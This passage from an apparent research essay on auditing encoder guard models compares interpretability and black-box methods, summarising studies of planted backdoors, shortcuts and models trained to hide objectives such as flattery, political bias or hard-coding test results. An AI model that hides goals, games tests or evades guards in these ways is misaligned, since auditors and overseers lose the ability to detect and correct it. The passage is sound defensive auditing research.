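| SAE features | Activations | Hours to train the SAE, then about the same as a probe | Unexpected cues, if the SAE has a feature for them |
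| Gradient-guided search | Gradients | About 7 minutes per 100,000 variants | Adversarial inputs, strong shortcuts, some backdoor triggers |
| Certified robustness (by smoothing) | Outputs | About 4 seconds per text | None directly, but it can rule out some |
| Circuit analysis | Activations, and the ability to change them | A minute for all heads, hours for all edges, then days of an analyst's time | Components behind an error the auditor already has |

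For models of this size, the methods differ little in the compute they need, but they differ in how much of the analyst's time they take and in what the auditor must have at the start. Patching needs a pair of texts that shows the fault, so someone has to find the fault before circuit analysis can explain it. Circuit analysis can then find more faults only if the explanation leads the auditor to errors they did not know about.

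### What a certificate can rule out

Certified robustness is the only method in the table that can prove the absence of a fault. Randomised smoothing is one way to get a certificate. A program makes many copies of a text, hides most of the tokens in each copy at random, and runs the guard on every copy. The smoothed guard flags the text if the original guard flags more than half the copies.

Suppose the text has n tokens, each copy shows k of them, and an attacker replaces r. The attacker can affect only the copies that show at least one replaced token. Their share is

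Δ = 1 − C(n−r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. If the guard flags a share p of the copies of the original text, the attacker can lower this share to p − Δ at most. The verdict is therefore certain to survive if

p − Δ > 0.5

For a text of 60 tokens with six visible in each copy, replacing three tokens affects 27.5% of the copies. A certificate against three replacements therefore requires the guard to flag more than 77.5% of the copies. A certificate against six requires more than 98.4%, and no certificate is possible against seven. The program estimates the flagged share from a sample of about 1,000 copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

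A certificate against three token replacements also covers any backdoor whose trigger replaces three tokens of the text, even if the trigger is unknown. None of the backdoor searches can provide this guarantee.

However, the guard has to recognise an attack from a tenth of its words, and running it a thousand times per text removes the speed that makes encoders attractive. The certificate applies only to the smoothed guard and doesn't cover added tokens, which were enough to defeat most of the guards that Bassani and Sanchez tested. It also guarantees that a verdict is stable, not that it is correct, so a false alarm can be certified too.

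### White-box access without circuits

People sometimes defend circuit analysis with arguments for white-box access. In their 2024 paper on audits, Casper and colleagues argue that examining outputs alone can reveal failures but can't rule them out without further assumptions, because no one can try every input. An auditor who understands the computation can predict behaviour on whole classes of inputs, and can trace a problem to a part of the model, which allows a more precise repair. Casper and colleagues concede that thorough analysis of large models is still an open challenge, but a small encoder is easier to analyse.

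The objection is that most of the benefits of white-box access don't depend on circuits. Casper and colleagues list five evaluation techniques that need such access or its equivalent through an interface: gradient-based attacks, hybrid attacks that combine these with other methods, attacks on activations, fine-tuning, and mechanistic interpretability. An auditor can use the first four without tracing circuits. Attacks on activations are particularly useful for text because activations, unlike tokens, can be changed continuously.

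The main example given of what interpretability offers also works with a probe, a classifier trained on a model's internal representations. Suppose an auditor worries that a language model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. If no probe can tell conservative users from liberal ones, this is stronger evidence against the problem than a set of sample answers would be.

The same test is even more informative for a guard with a linear classification head. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a moderation filter gives higher scores to comments that mention a certain group. The filter's logit difference is a linear function of the pooled vector, so if no linear probe on that vector can separate comments that mention the group from otherwise similar ones, the filter's score can't separate them either. This conclusion holds only for comments like those tested. A probe will often succeed,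 because encoders represent most of the words they process, and the auditor then still has to check whether the score depends on that information.

Casper and colleagues also recommend access to training data and documentation, which they call outside-the-box access. This may be the most efficient way to find shortcuts. Feng and colleagues came to suspect WildGuard's refusal shortcut just by counting labels in its training data.

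To support Premise 4, circuits therefore have to add something for an auditor who already has gradients, probes and the training data.

### Auditors looking for planted faults

Researchers can measure what a tool adds by planting a fault and checking whether auditors find it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting 12 trojans in an image classifier. The triggers included small patches such as a smiley face, visual styles such as wood grain, and ordinary objects such as a fork.

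The first test applied 16 attribution tools to images that already contained a patch trigger. Most had trouble highlighting the trigger better than a simple edge detector. This is a poor result because the test was easier than a real audit, where the auditor would not have the triggered images.

Nine other tools needed no such images. They generate pictures that push the classifier towards the wrong label, much as gradient-guided search does with text. For each tool, 100 people looked at the pictures and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half of the time, and none worked when the trigger was a visual style. The best tools came from research on adversarial attacks. Showing people the pictures from all nine tools together gave the highest score, but the lead was not statistically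 significant.

In one comparison, pictures that strongly activate neurons inside the network were less helpful for finding triggers than pictures that activate the output for the wrong label. Casper and colleagues think that a trigger usually acts through patterns across many neurons, and that inspecting single neurons turns up distracting features. Circuit analysis might avoid this problem by measuring which components cause the wrong label, but they did not test it.

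Later experiments used language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, and three found it. Four teams are far too few to rank tools. If each team had the same chance of success, three successes in four would be consistent with a chance anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The teams also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

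In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) solved the problem of repetition by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a decoder, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and the other half from documents describing it. They then trained each model by one of two methods not to admit its behaviour.

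The auditing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and raw text that the model continues | 58.0% |
| Chat, and messages the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
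| Chat, and answers whose opening words the agent's tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box, and in each, a second language model wrote many varied inputs for the agent. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than chat alone. Tools that use the model's internals gave mixed results. On models trained with documents and the weaker method against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger method, they lowered it by three to four points. SAEs helped little overall.

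An SAE helped in one case. The agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with SAE features, because features about regulation led it to ask about that subject. But two of the black-box tools led to success in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

The tools sometimes produced the right evidence, but the agent failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tools and agents, and suggest it may narrow as agents become more capable. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might therefore get more from the internal tools.

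These results are only weak evidence against Premise 4. All the successful black-box tools work by making the model generate text, which an encoder guard doesn't do. A black-box auditor of a guard sees only its scores, so black-box tools are a weaker alternative to internal tools there. The comparison also included no circuit-tracing tools.

None of these auditing experiments tested an encoder guard or a retriever. The closest work on encoders, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), involved no auditors. It planted shortcuts in BERT classifiers for film reviews and toxic comments. In the simplest version, one added token determined the label. In harder versions, the label depended on two tokens appearing together, or on their order.

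The classifiers followed the planted rule almost perfectly when the tokens were present. On the ordinary toxicity test, accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 points from 93.2%, which supports Premise 2. The researchers then checked whether attribution methods ranked the planted tokens highest, and the results depended heavily on technical settings. Some of the most popular versions did badly even on simple shortcuts, while one that earlier researchers had dismissed as too simple did very well on BERT. In one sentence about a film, different methods ranked the word "eastwood" as the most important, the least important and somewhere in between.

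An auditor who tried only one attribution method could easily miss a shortcut that another would reveal, so circuit analysis may still help. Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names as shortcuts and used the circuit that processes them to build a new attribution method, which traces the decisions of single attention heads back to words. They report that it detects shortcuts well, and that switching off the heads it identifies removes much of the shortcut's effect while leaving other classification mostly intact. But they designed the method after studying the kind of shortcut they tested it on, and they worked in GPT-2, so a blind test on an encoder would be more convincing.

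### Sparse autoencoders and plain probes

Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shows how an internal method can seem useful until someone improves the alternative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a decoder, for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some probes used the activations directly and others used SAE features.

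For a fair comparison, the study simulated a practitioner who picks the best method for each task on validation data and then applies it to new texts, with and without SAE probes among the options. With SAE probes available, the practitioner would have picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. SAE probes also brought no overall gain when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. Plain probes did better when many labels were wrong or when the test texts differed from the training texts.

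For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations. The feature responded to the English words more than to the idea. Someone auditing a guard could similarly mislabel a feature "request to ignore instructions" when it responds only to common English wordings of such a request.

Earlier work reported a small advantage for SAE probes that combine features from all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced part of this effect. These probes beat plain probes on 19.6% of tasks when the plain probes read only the last token, but on 8.7% when the plain probes could also use all tokens.

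Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped the researchers discover a shortcut in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A feature for punctuation separated the two groups well because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. But a plain probe would have led to the same discovery. When the researchers ran one over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE had a clearer advantage on a grammar dataset with many wrong labels, where a single feature classified the mislabelled sentences more accurately than a plain probe did.

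Fomin found that neither plain probes nor sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes were consistently better when whole attack datasets were held out. On Llama 3.1 8B, the plain probe had an AUC of 0.912 and the SAE probe 0.838. On Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe was more accurate, at 76.2% compared with 68.3% for the plain probe. An auditor could reasonably use an SAE to get ideas about shortcuts, but should not expect it to detect attacks better than a plain probe.

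None of this refutes Premise 4, because SAE features are not circuits. But it shows that a fair test of the premise must give auditors without circuit tools equally good alternatives and as much time to use them.

### A trial that would test the premise

A fair trial would use encoder guards that look sound on ordinary tests but contain a planted fault. The organisers could plant three kinds:

- Shortcuts, using the rules that Bastings and colleagues used, with single tokens, pairs and ordered pairs.
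- Weaknesses, made by labelling every attack in one style, such as invoices, as safe in the training data.
- Backdoors, with triggers that do not come from any published word list.

The planted faults should vary in strength, because Casper and colleagues warn that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than real faults. The actor-name experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues show how to adjust a fault's strength. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model got every review with a misleading name wrong. When a name appeared in 0.1% of reviews and matched its label 80% of the time, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name still fell by four points. Before the trial, the organisers should confirm that each fault works and that an otherwise identical model trained on the unaltered data lacks it.

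Teams of auditors, split into two groups, would then get the weights, the training data with the planted examples removed, and a fixed amount of time. They would not know which fault a model has, or whether it has one. Both groups could use attribution, probes, SAEs and gradient-guided search, but only one could also patch activations and trace connections. Because both groups have the same access, a difference in their results would measure what circuit analysis adds.

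The number of models depends on how large a difference the trial should detect. If the groups find shares p₁ and p₂ of the faults, and p̄ is the average of the two, each group needs to audit

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

faulty models. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 50% against 80%, n is about 39. For 50% against 65%, it is about 170, so a trial of practical size could detect only a large advantage.

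The formula also assumes that audits are independent. If each team audits five models and its results are slightly correlated (a ρ of 0.1 in the correction that Kaur uses for families of similar tests), the number of models needed per group rises from 39 to 55. Testing whether circuits help with backdoors in particular would take 39 backdoored models per group, because an average over all three kinds of fault could hide a large benefit for one of them. Both groups can use the same models, as long as no team audits a model twice.

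The trial also needs clean models, because a team that reports a fault in every model would otherwise get a perfect score. With 20 clean models and no false alarms, the rule of three would bound a group's false-alarm rate at about 15%. Clean models can still have faults, though. Sheshadri and colleagues had this problem with quirks that Llama had before they trained it. The best solution is to require each team to submit a testable claim, such as a description of texts that the guard will misclassify. The organisers then write new texts that fit the description and run the guard on them. If the guard misclassifies them, the fault is real, and the organisers can count it separately if nobody planted it.

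With 39 faulty and 20 clean models per group, the trial requires 118 audits. If each audit takes two people two days, the trial takes 472 person-days, or about two years of work for one person. AI agents could do the audits for much less and repeat each one, but repeating audits of the same model is no substitute for auditing more models. The results would also partly reflect how well agents use circuit tools, which may differ from how well a trained analyst uses them.

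### Circuit findings as a source of tests

Until someone runs such a trial, Premise 4 remains unproven, and auditors should not treat a circuit finding as a final judgement on a guard. The most defensible way to use the finding is to choose a behavioural test that can confirm or refute it.

Suppose patching links the false alarm on "Password updated." to a head that reads from "password" and has a large effect in short records but a small one in long emails. The auditor can then predict that the guard will flag other short records about login details, but not the same words in a long email. To test this, the auditor writes 100 short records about login details, 100 short records about other subjects and 100 long emails that mention login details. If the guard flags 70, 5 and 4 of them respectively, the prediction holds and the developer has a new group of false alarms to repair. If it flags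 12, 10 and 11, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

This procedure works even though circuits are often unreliable, because a wrong circuit wastes some of the auditor's time but can't produce a false report. The audit of the model biased against AI regulation followed the same pattern, using SAE features instead of a circuit. The study of adversarial suffixes did too, and interpreting a few neurons led to readable texts that also worked on a larger guard model.

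The procedure can't show that a guard is safe. If an auditor finds no suspicious component, or if the predicted errors do not appear, the guard may still have faults that the auditor never thought to look for.

It makes sense to start with quick methods, such as running each token through the guard on its own and counting words in the training data. Leaving out one dataset at a time takes more computing. Patching is worth the analyst's time when these methods leave an error unexplained, or when a repair has removed the known errors and the developer wants to know whether the cause remains.

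Auditors who work this way could also collect evidence on Premise 4 with almost no extra work, by recording which method suggested the test for each confirmed fault and how many hours it took. They could then use these records to check whether patching regularly leads to faults that word counts and searches had missed.
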